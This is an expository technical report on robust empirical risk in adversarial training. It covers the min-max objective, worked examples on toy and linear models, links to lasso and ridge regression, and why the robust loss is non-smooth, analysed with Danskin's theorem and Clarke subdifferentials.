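# Robust empirical risk under adversarial perturbations and how to minimise it when it is not smooth

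## What is robust empirical risk?

Robust empirical risk is a machine-learning model's average error on its training examples after an imaginary adversary has changed each one, within a fixed limit, in whatever way increases the error most. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the unchanged examples, whereas robust training minimises this worst-case average.

The idea became important for neural networks after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that accurate image classifiers fail on images altered so slightly that a person can hardly see the change. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

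### From ordinary risk to robust risk

Take n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each xᵢ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and yᵢ is its correct label. A model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(θ; x, y) scores how badly the model does on input x when the right answer is y. The empirical risk is the average loss over the examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation chooses θ to make this average small. The average is called "empirical" to distinguish it from the population risk, which is the expected loss over the distribution that produced the examples. We can't compute the population risk directly because we don't know that distribution.

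The robust version puts a maximum inside the sum:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Here δᵢ is the change the adversary makes to example i, chosen from a perturbation set that is usually a ball of radius ε in some norm. The robust loss on an example is the maximum loss over this set, as a function of θ. The inner problem is to find the worst δᵢ for a fixed θ, and the outer problem is to choose θ. Adversarial training alternates between the two to minimise the whole expression, exactly or approximately.

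Terminology and notation vary between papers. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use δ for the radius in the same objective for linear models. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, call ε the adversarial budget. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls robust empirical risk "adversarial empirical risk".

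With ε = 0, the robust risk is the ordinary risk, and increasing ε never lowers it. Every example has its own δᵢ, so the inner problem splits into n separate problems. If the worst loss in the ball is small, no attack inside the ball can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) regard this guarantee as the main attraction of robust risk. For the empirical version, the guarantee covers only the training examples, not new data.

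The label yᵢ stays fixed when the input changes, which is reasonable only if ε is small. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore limits ε so that the true label is the same throughout the ball. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead changes the definition so that a perturbation does not count as adversarial if it alters the label given by a reference classifier.

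The choice of norm is also an assumption about the attacker. An ℓ∞ ball lets every coordinate change by up to ε. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, and an ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, which favours large changes to a few coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the ℓ∞ ball by sensor precision. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. This argument is good for very small ε. For larger radii, the ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues list better notions of similarity as future work.

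### Three points on a line

Suppose the training points are at 2, 0.5 and −1, with labels +, + and −. The model predicts + to the right of a threshold t and − to the left. Any t between −1 and 0.5 classifies all three points correctly, so minimising the number of training errors doesn't favour any of these thresholds over another.

Suppose the adversary can now move each point by up to ε = 0.7. Moving a point towards the threshold can cause an error. The point at 0.5 can reach −0.2, and the point at −1 can reach −0.3. A threshold makes no robust error only if it lies between −0.3 and −0.2, as t = −0.25 does. The threshold t = 0, which made no errors on the original data, now makes one robust error because the adversary can move the point at 0.5 across it.

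At ε = 0.8 the point at 0.5 can reach −0.3 and the point at −1 can reach −0.2. These ranges overlap because the points are 1.5 apart and the adversary can move each one 0.8 towards the other, 1.6 in all. No threshold, or any more flexible classifier, can be robust at both points, because whatever label it gives an input in the overlap is wrong for one of them. The lowest achievable robust error is one in three, for example with t = −0.5. The previously preferred t = −0.25 now gets two of the three points wrong.

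Pydi and Jog (2019) compute the same kind of limit for real image datasets in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. Where the limit is above zero, no algorithm can be fully accurate against the adversary, even on the training set.

### Why a surrogate replaces the error count

The example counted errors, but training almost never does. The count, or 0-1 loss, is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined and gives no direction to methods that follow the slope. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that minimising the count is also NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), even for linear rules. According to *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015), this remains so even when a nearly perfect linear rule exists and the goal is only to find a rule slightly better than guessing.

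One therefore minimises a surrogate, a loss with usable slopes, in place of the error count. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction. The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and *Supervised Classification* (2017) explains that such upper bounds are useful because a low surrogate risk ensures a low error rate. The inequality still holds when both losses are replaced by their worst case over the same ball, so the robust hinge risk is also an upper bound on the robust error rate.

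Suppose we score the three points with f(x) = w(x + 0.25), where w > 0, which keeps the threshold at −0.25. At ε = 0.7 the adversary can move 0.5 and −1 to within 0.05 of the threshold but not over it. The robust hinge loss on each is max(1 − 0.05w, 0), which reaches zero at w = 20. At ε = 0.8 both points can cross the threshold by 0.05, and each loss becomes 1 + 0.05w, which increases with w. If the threshold can also move, with score wx + b, the two losses sum to at least 2 + 0.1w. The minimum is at w = 0 and b = 1, where the score no longer depends on x and the model always predicts +. It makes one error on the three points, which is the fewest possible.

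A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its population risk to the minimum also drives the error rate to the minimum. The hinge and logistic losses are consistent in ordinary classification, but *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex surrogate is consistent for every distribution once an adversary is present.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives an example in which minimising a convex surrogate fails to minimise the robust error. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the two labels are equally likely at every input. Consider a score of 1/k everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/k. As k grows, all scores approach zero, which is optimal for a convex surrogate on such data. But every input lies within ε of the centre, so the adversary can flip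 any prediction and the robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant prediction. Frank considers such cases atypical. When the data distribution has a density, the usual convex losses fail only if the best robust classifier is not unique in a certain sense. Some non-convex losses, such as a shifted sigmoid, avoid the failure for all distributions but are harder to optimise.

### Poisoning, random noise and shared budgets

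In data poisoning, the adversary acts before training, so the learner receives a corrupted dataset and wants a model that works on clean data. Robust empirical risk instead assumes that the training data are sound and the tampering comes later. The δᵢ in the formula are hypothetical changes that the learner computes for itself. Minimising this risk does not repair a poisoned dataset, because it applies a planted example's false label to the whole ball around that example. The distinction between the two settings is not strict, however. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) supposes that a disturbance has already entered the observed samples and still arrives at a min-max problem of this general form. The paper distinguishes its approach from robust statistics, which analyses how a given estimator reacts to contamination and does not by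 itself produce a new one.

Random noise causes much less error than adversarial perturbations of the same maximum size. Suppose each of the three points moves by a random amount, uniform between −0.8 and 0.8, and the threshold is −0.25. The points at 0.5 and −1 each cross it about 3% of the time, so the average error is about 2%. The robust error for the same threshold and radius is 67%. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For a linear score with 784 weights of equal size m (one per pixel of a small digit image), the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score by 784εm. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so the typical shift is about 28εm.

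Experiments also show that a network can withstand random noise and still fail on adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues distorted images of handwritten digits to fool one particular small network. An average distortion of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Training on noise does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise and measured errors of 86.2% and 90.4% on adversarial images, about the same as the 89.4% of a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. They made those images with a quick one-step approximation to the worst case, so the true robust error was probably higher, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference from training on noise. *Probabilistically Robust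 Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise between the average and worst case, partly because training for the worst case tends to reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

In distributional robustness, the adversary moves the data distribution as a whole. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits this move by a Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average distance that data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The examples then share one limit, so the adversary can leave some alone and move others further. If the three points can move a total of 2.1, or 0.7 each on average, the adversary can move both 0.5 and −1 across the threshold at −0.25, because each has to move only a little over 0.75. This causes two errors, whereas the adversary caused none with a separate limit of 0.7 per point.

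Pydi and Jog prove in general that an adversary with an average budget of ε is at least as strong as one who may move each point by ε. The two are equally strong if the distance counts the longest single move instead of the average. This is compatible with the view of Xu and colleagues, who find separate limits overly conservative and prefer a shared budget as the gentler option, because their budget c caps the sum of all the moves and they compare it with letting every point move by c.

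### Origins

The min-max form predates its use with neural networks. Robust optimisation seeks decisions that hold up under the worst data in a stated "uncertainty set", and Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Xu and colleagues cite several robust classifiers from the early 2000s. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied the framework to neural networks and wrote the objective as a sum of per-example maxima.

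Two years later, Mądry and colleagues used the population expectation in place of the sum. They contributed more through their interpretation of the formula than through the formula itself. They interpreted attacks on a network, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), as attempts to solve the inner problem, and defences that train on attacked inputs as attempts to solve the outer one.

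### Some vocabulary from optimisation

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point of a convex function that is lowest in its neighbourhood is also lowest everywhere. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so if the loss is convex in θ for every fixed perturbation, the robust risk is convex too. Linear models with the usual losses meet this condition, but neural networks do not.

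A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. In this report, a function is smooth if it has a gradient everywhere and that gradient is Lipschitz. A smooth function therefore has no kinks, and its curvature is bounded.

Gradient descent repeats the step θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ), where the gradient ∇F points in the direction of steepest increase and η is the step size. The function F(u) = u² is smooth and has gradient 2u, so with η = 0.2 each step multiplies u by 0.6, and the steps shrink as u approaches the minimum at zero. The slope of F(u) = |u| is +1 or −1 however close u is to zero, so with the same η every step has length 0.2. Starting from 0.1, the method alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever.

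At its kink, u = 0, |u| has no gradient, so algorithms use a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph there and stays on or below it. Every number from −1 to 1 qualifies, and together these numbers form the subdifferential. An algorithm has to pick one. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, pick the smallest in magnitude, which is zero for |u|, and point out that automatic differentiation in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, follows the same convention. Subgradient descent can still converge for a convex function with kinks if the steps shrink over time, but a single step may fail to lower the function, or even raise it.

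## What does the robust risk of a linear model look like?

A linear model multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a weight and adds up the results to get the score w·x. The weights w are the model's parameters. For a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution, so we can replace the maximum in the robust risk with a formula and use it to find the kinks.

### The worst margin

In classification with labels +1 and −1, the margin y w·x is positive when the score w·x has the right sign. If the adversary adds δ to the input, the margin becomes y w·x + y w·δ. The adversary cannot change the first term, so it chooses δ to make the second as negative as possible.

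The dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The perturbation set is the same ball scaled by ε, and it is symmetric, so the lowest possible value of y w·δ is −ε‖w‖∗. The worst margin is therefore

y w·x − ε‖w‖∗

In an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, with δ = −ε y sign(w), so the margin falls by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. In an ℓ2 ball, the most harmful direction is along w or against it, depending on the label, and the margin falls by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In an ℓ1 ball, the adversary puts the whole perturbation into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, where it does the most damage, so the dual norm is ℓ∞, the size of that weight.

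None of these perturbations depends on x, so one shift is the worst for every example labelled +1, and the opposite shift is the worst for every example labelled −1. Ribeiro and colleagues show in their 2025 paper on algorithms that, for a linear model, a single FGSM step finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly, so PGD's repeated steps bring no improvement.

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the same formula for scores w·x + b. The constant b does not appear in the penalty because the adversary cannot change it. Their result holds for any loss that decreases as the margin grows, since the worst loss is then simply the loss at the worst margin. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), the robust loss is

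log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖∗))

For the 0-1 loss, the model is robust at a correctly classified x if the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in the adversary's norm, exceeds ε. This distance is y w·x / ‖w‖∗.

A linear model with weights w = (2, −1) has a margin of 2 − 1 = 1 at the point x = (1, 1) with label y = +1. With ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary moves x to (0.9, 1.1), and the margin falls to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − ε‖w‖₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The logistic loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403. To change the prediction, the adversary needs a radius of at least 1/3, which is the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary.

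### The squared loss

In regression, y is a number to predict and the error is the residual r = y − w·x. The adversary can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction and chooses the direction away from the target. This increases the absolute residual to |r| + ε‖w‖∗, so the robust squared loss is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

If the target in the example is 2 instead of a class label, the residual is 1 and the loss rises from 1 to (1 + 0.3)² = 1.69.

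*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives both formulas from a more general one. As δ ranges over the ball, the score takes every value between w·x − ε‖w‖∗ and w·x + ε‖w‖∗. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. So for any loss that is convex in the score, the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at these two scores, however many coordinates x has.

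The table gives the results for the same w and x with ε = 0.1 in each norm. The ℓ∞ adversary does the most damage because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, which contains the ℓ1 ball.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Worst change to x | Worst margin | Robust logistic loss | Robust squared loss, target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | – | – | 1 | 0.313 | 1 |
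| ℓ∞ | 3 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.403 | 1.69 |
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | (−0.089, 0.045) | 0.776 | 0.378 | 1.50 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.371 | 1.44 |

### Convexity, and a penalty inside the loss

Both robust losses are convex in w because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The formulas also show this. Every norm is convex, so −y w·x + ε‖w‖∗ and |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗ are convex in w. The robust logistic loss applies log(1 + exp(z)), which is convex and increasing, to the first expression. The robust squared loss squares the second, which is never negative, and squaring is convex and increasing on nonnegative numbers. Applying a convex increasing function to a convex function preserves convexity, so both losses are convex.

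The term ε‖w‖∗ resembles a regularisation penalty, which is added to a training objective to discourage large weights, but it has a different effect because it is inside the loss. Doubling w to (4, −2) in the example doubles the worst margin to 1.4 and lowers the robust logistic loss from 0.403 to 0.220, even though the norm doubles too. With ε = 0.4, the worst margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the same doubling raises the loss from 0.798 to 0.913. The robust loss discourages large weights only where the adversary can change the prediction. If some w keeps every training point further than ε from the boundary, scaling it up drives the robust logistic risk towards zero, and no finite w attains the minimum. Adding an ordinary penalty would ensure that a finite minimiser exists.

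Khim and Loh make a similar comparison for the hinge loss. The robust hinge loss is zero for an example whose worst-case margin is at least 1, so the norm of w adds nothing to the loss there. Adding ε‖w‖∗ to the average hinge loss instead penalises the norm however well the model does. This penalised loss is an upper bound on the robust hinge risk, but the bound is loose when a good robust classifier exists.

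### Where the kinks are

The logistic function is smooth, so any kink in the robust logistic loss comes from ‖w‖∗. Its position depends on the adversary's norm:

- For ℓ2 perturbations, the only kink is at w = 0, where the graph of ‖w‖₂ has a tip like that of a cone.
- For ℓ∞ perturbations, the penalty is |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which has a kink wherever any coordinate of w is zero.
- For ℓ1 perturbations, the penalty is the size of the largest coordinate, and it has a kink where two or more coordinates tie for largest. At w = (2, −2), enlarging either weight raises the norm, but shrinking just one of them leaves it at 2.

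These kinks are at the same w for every example and all bend upwards, so they cannot cancel in the average.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) plots the loss for a model with two weights. The kinks form a single point for ℓ2 attacks, a cross along the axes for ℓ∞ and a diagonal cross for ℓ1. An objective that averages over the three kinds of attack has all of these kinks. The paper places the ℓ1 kinks wherever any two coordinates are equal in size. This is correct for two weights but too broad for more than two. At w = (3, 1, 1), for example, the second and third weights are equal, but small changes to them do not affect the largest weight, so there is no kink.

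The squared loss has further kinks, which appear when we expand the square:

(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)² = r² + 2ε|r| ‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

In the ℓ∞ example, the three terms are 1, 0.6 and 0.09. The first term is smooth. The second contains |r|, so it has a kink where the residual is zero, unless w is also zero. The robust risk therefore has a kink at every nonzero w that fits some training example exactly, meaning w·xᵢ = yᵢ.

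If we change the target in the example to 1, w = (2, −1) fits it exactly, and the robust loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The robust loss rises at a rate of 0.66 per unit if we increase the first weight slightly, and 0.54 per unit if we decrease it. The ordinary squared loss is flat at this point.

Xiao and colleagues' formula for linear regression doesn't have these kinks at individual residuals, because it combines all the residuals into one Euclidean length before adding the norm. This is correct only if the adversary can share a budget between examples.

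### Sparse weights

A minimum at a kink can stay there when the data change a little, because the loss can rise steeply on both sides, so small changes in these slopes don't move it. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, and almost any change in the data moves the minimum.

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the kinks are where single weights equal zero, so many weights of the best model can be exactly zero. The subdifferential gives the condition for this. Let aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the worst margin of example i. This number is between 0 and 1 and is larger for examples that the model classifies badly. In robust logistic regression, a weight wⱼ can be zero at the minimum only if

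|Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ| ≤ ε Σᵢ aᵢ

Dividing both sides by Σᵢ aᵢ turns the left side into a weighted average of how strongly feature j is associated with the label. When this average is at most ε, the adversary can cancel it by shifting the feature by up to ε in every example, so the best model gives the feature zero weight.

With ℓ2 perturbations, there is no kink where a single weight is zero and the others are not, so the solution usually keeps all the features, although the kink at w = 0 allows the whole weight vector to become zero. With ℓ1 perturbations, the kinks favour solutions in which several weights share the largest magnitude. For regression with any norm, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that w = 0 minimises the robust risk exactly when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the vector of targets, and the norm in the numerator is the adversary's.

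### Exact fit to the data

The kinks at zero residual favour models that fit training examples exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with a dataset of one example. In the simplest case, with x = 1, y = 1 and a single weight w, the robust loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Between w = 0 and w = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − ε)w. For every ε below 1, this expression decreases until w = 1, so the best model fits the example exactly. For every ε above 1, the minimum is at w = 0, so the solution jumps from 1 to 0 as ε passes 1.

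Ridge regression and the lasso are the two standard ways to shrink the weights of a linear regression. Ridge adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared error and the lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, where λ is the strength of the penalty. On the same single example, ridge gives w = 1/(1 + λ), and the lasso gives w = 1 − λ/2 until w reaches zero at λ = 2. Both move away from the exact fit as soon as λ is positive.

The same contrast holds for larger datasets when there are more weights than examples and the inputs are linearly independent. Many choices of w then fit the data exactly. The robust squared risk of an exact fit is ε²‖w‖∗², so the best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it minimises the robust risk for every positive ε up to the threshold

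1 / (n‖α‖∞)

where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. They confirmed the threshold in simulations with 60 examples and 200 features. As ε decreased, the training error of the robust model dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas ridge and the lasso approached zero gradually.

An exact fit is not always desirable, because it reproduces the noise in the targets. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, with Gaussian noise and enough examples, their guarantee on prediction error requires a radius above the exact-fit threshold.

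### Ridge, lasso and square-root lasso

The expanded square shows how the robust objective differs from the older methods. Averaged over the examples, and with ℓ∞ perturbations, it is

mean(r²) + 2ε mean(|r|) ‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

The middle term resembles the lasso penalty, except that its strength depends on how well the model fits. This difference disappears if every feature has mean zero, all targets are positive and the weights are small enough that no residual is negative. Then mean(|r|) equals the mean target for all such w, so the penalty depends on w only through ‖w‖₁. The robust solution is therefore also a lasso solution for some λ, though Ribeiro and colleagues have no formula for λ.

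Their experiment on a standard diabetes dataset, with 10 variables for 442 patients, fits this account. They plotted the weights as the penalty or the radius varied, and the curves for the lasso and ℓ∞ robust regression were almost indistinguishable. The curves for ridge and ℓ2 robust regression were also similar, except that the robust weights reached exactly zero at a large radius, whereas ridge weights only shrink towards zero. Ridge is a poor substitute for robust regression when the attack uses the ℓ∞ norm, because the ℓ1 norm of w can be up to √d times its ℓ2 norm, where d is the number of features.

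The penalty grows with the residuals, so noisier targets strengthen it without any change to ε. Guaranteeing a small prediction error with the lasso requires a λ proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for ℓ∞ robust regression with a radius proportional to √(log d / n), where d is the number of features, so the radius can be chosen without knowing the noise level.

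The later paper on algorithms turns this into a default rule, which replaces the targets with random Gaussian noise z, computes ‖Xᵀz‖∞ / ‖z‖₁ many times, and takes the 95th percentile as ε. A dataset of pure noise then gives w = 0 about 95% of the time, by the condition for a zero solution. Ribeiro and colleagues used this rule to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes and obtained an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.35. A lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation obtained 0.38, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A radius chosen this way reflects the size and noise of the sample, not the power of a real attacker.

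The square-root lasso also works without knowledge of the noise level. It minimises √mean(r²) + λ‖w‖₁, so it takes the root of the average squared error before adding the penalty. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that it differs from ℓ∞ robust regression only in how the adversary may divide the budget. If example i has its own radius tᵢ and every tᵢ is at most ε, the result is the robust squared risk. If only the root mean square of the tᵢ has to stay within ε, the worst case is

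(√mean(r²) + ε‖w‖∗)²

For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is the square of the square-root lasso objective with λ = ε, and it has the same minimiser. Limiting the plain average of the moves would not work, because the adversary could move a tiny fraction of the data extremely far and make the squared loss grow without bound.

Suppose two examples have residuals 0 and 2, and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.3. With separate budgets, the robust risk is (0.3² + 2.3²)/2 ≈ 2.69. With a shared budget, the adversary uses the whole budget on the example that the model fits badly, and the risk is (√2 + 0.3)² ≈ 2.94. The zero residual then causes no kink, because the residual part of the square-root lasso has a kink only where every residual is zero.

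Stefansson and colleagues also find that the square-root lasso keeps the exact fit up to a radius at least as large as in ℓ∞ robust regression, and usually larger. Their formulas imply that it reaches w = 0 at a radius no larger than in robust regression. It therefore passes from an exact fit to w = 0 over a narrower range of ε.

### Classifiers that are not linear

We can also write the robust 0-1 risk of a general binary classifier as ordinary risk plus a regulariser. Let u(x) be the predicted label, 0 or 1. For an example labelled 0, the adversary looks for the largest value of u within distance ε, and for an example labelled 1, the smallest. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) call the average increase in loss, divided by ε, the adversarial total variation. The robust risk is the ordinary risk plus ε times this quantity. An example contributes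 to the regulariser only if the classifier is right at x and wrong somewhere within ε of x, so the regulariser roughly measures the length of the decision boundary near the data. In the earlier example of three points on a line, with the threshold at −0.25 and ε = 0.8, the ordinary error is zero, so the whole robust error of two in three comes from the regulariser. If u may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem is convex in u, though not in the parameters of a neural network that computes u. The regulariser is still not smooth, because it contains a maximum and a minimum of u within ε of each example. Bungert and Schmitt derive its subdifferential as a step towards algorithms that take the kinks into account.

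## Why is the robust risk non-smooth, and by how much?

Take one training example and write g(θ, δ) for its loss when the parameters are θ and the adversary adds δ to the input. The robust loss is

φ(θ) = max { g(θ, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Each fixed δ gives one curve over θ, and the graph of φ is the upper edge of all these curves. Even if every curve is smooth, the upper edge has a kink wherever one curve overtakes another at a different slope. For linear models, the kinks are visible in the formula for the robust loss. Neural networks have no such formula, but we can still say where the kinks are and bound their size.

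*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is the logistic loss for the label −1. The loss increases with θx, so the worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0, the loss at a fixed input x′ has slope x′/2 in θ, so the slope of the robust loss jumps there from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2.

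With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the robust loss has its minimum at the kink, where the model's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights are also optimal for linear classifiers with more than two classes once the radius is large enough. A large enough ball contains the zero vector, so the adversary can replace the input with zero. A linear model without a constant term then gives every class the same score, so no weights have a lower robust loss than zero weights.

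### Danskin's theorem

J. M. Danskin's 1967 book on max-min problems and weapons allocation contains the standard result on the slope of a maximum. It assumes that the perturbation set is compact (closed and bounded, as a norm ball is), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that the gradient ∇g(θ, δ) with respect to θ is continuous in θ and δ together. Call δ a maximiser at θ if it attains the maximum in φ(θ). The directional derivative φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ changes as we move from θ in the direction h. According to the theorem, it exists for every h and equals

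φ′(θ; h) = max { h·∇g(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ }

To see why, take any maximiser δ at θ. The robust loss at θ + th is at least g(θ + th, δ), so φ rises at least as fast as the curve for δ. It cannot rise faster than the steepest of the curves for maximisers at θ, because the maximisers at θ + th come arbitrarily close to maximisers at θ as t shrinks to zero.

The earlier regression example, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), target 1 and ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, has two maximisers. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1) raises the prediction from 1 to 1.3, and (−0.1, 0.1) lowers it to 0.7. The gradients of the squared loss at these two perturbations are (0.66, 0.54) and (−0.54, −0.66). If we increase the first weight, the losses at the two perturbations change at rates of 0.66 and −0.54, so the robust loss rises at a rate of 0.66. If we decrease it, the rates are −0.66 and 0.54, so the robust loss rises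 at a rate of 0.54. These rates match those from the explicit formula.

The robust loss is differentiable at θ exactly when all maximisers there have the same gradient. A unique maximiser is enough, and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) separates this case from the general one, where only subgradients are available. Uniqueness is not necessary, though. If a model's design leaves out one pixel of an image, the adversary can change that pixel without affecting the loss or the gradient, so the resulting ties cause no kink. If the model includes the pixel but its weight happens to be zero, changing the pixel still does not affect the loss, but it does affect the derivative with respect to that weight, so there is a kink.

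Some papers quote the theorem without this condition. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum, as if the maximum always had a gradient. This does little harm if g is convex in θ, because the gradient at any maximiser δ is then a subgradient of φ:

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ) ≥ φ(θ) + ∇g(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ)

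*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses this to treat adversarial training as subgradient descent on a convex function. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a step computed from a single adversarial example can still raise the robust loss.

### Clarke's version

A non-convex function may have no ordinary subgradient at a kink. For example, −|u| has none at u = 0, because every line through the tip goes above the graph on at least one side.

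The mathematician F. H. Clarke introduced a subdifferential that avoids this problem by using slopes at nearby points. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set out the definitions. The Clarke directional derivative φ°(θ; h) is the largest limit of

[φ(θ′ + th) − φ(θ′)] / t

as θ′ approaches θ and t shrinks to zero from above. The Clarke subdifferential ∂φ(θ) is the set of vectors v for which v·h ≤ φ°(θ; h) in every direction h. It is never empty for a locally Lipschitz function. At u = 0 it is the interval from −1 to 1 for both |u| and −|u|, and for a convex function it is the same as the ordinary subdifferential.

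Under Danskin's assumptions, Clarke's version of the theorem gives the whole set:

∂φ(θ) = convex hull of { ∇g(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ }

The convex hull contains every weighted average of these gradients. In the logistic example at θ = 0, it is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 for ε = 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 for ε = 1.2. A minimum is possible only where the subdifferential contains zero, which here happens only for ε = 1.2.

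In the regression example, the subdifferential is the line segment between (0.66, 0.54) and (−0.54, −0.66). This segment passes close to zero but does not contain it, so w = (2, −1) is not a minimum, even though changing only the first weight, in either direction, raises the robust loss. Increasing the second weight while decreasing the first by the same amount lowers the loss, because the model still fits the target and ‖w‖₁ gets smaller.

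### The size of the jump

To limit the size of the kinks, suppose that the gradient of g with respect to θ changes by at most L_θ times the distance moved in θ, and by at most L_z times the distance moved in the input. We measure distances between inputs in the adversary's norm. Let δ₁ be a maximiser at θ₁ and δ₂ a maximiser at θ₂. Adding and subtracting ∇g(θ₂, δ₁) gives

‖∇g(θ₁, δ₁) − ∇g(θ₂, δ₂)‖

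≤ ‖∇g(θ₁, δ₁) − ∇g(θ₂, δ₁)‖ + ‖∇g(θ₂, δ₁) − ∇g(θ₂, δ₂)‖

≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_z‖δ₁ − δ₂‖

≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_z ε

The last step holds because two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. At a kink, every subgradient is a weighted average of gradients that satisfy the bound, so it satisfies the bound too. Averaging over the training examples preserves the bound, so the robust risk satisfies it as well.

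Liu and colleagues proved this bound in 2020. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, turned it into a definition. They call a function h η-approximately smooth if

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η

The robust loss satisfies this with β = L_θ and η = 2L_z ε. As ε goes to zero, the jump term disappears, leaving the ordinary loss's smoothness with constant L_θ.

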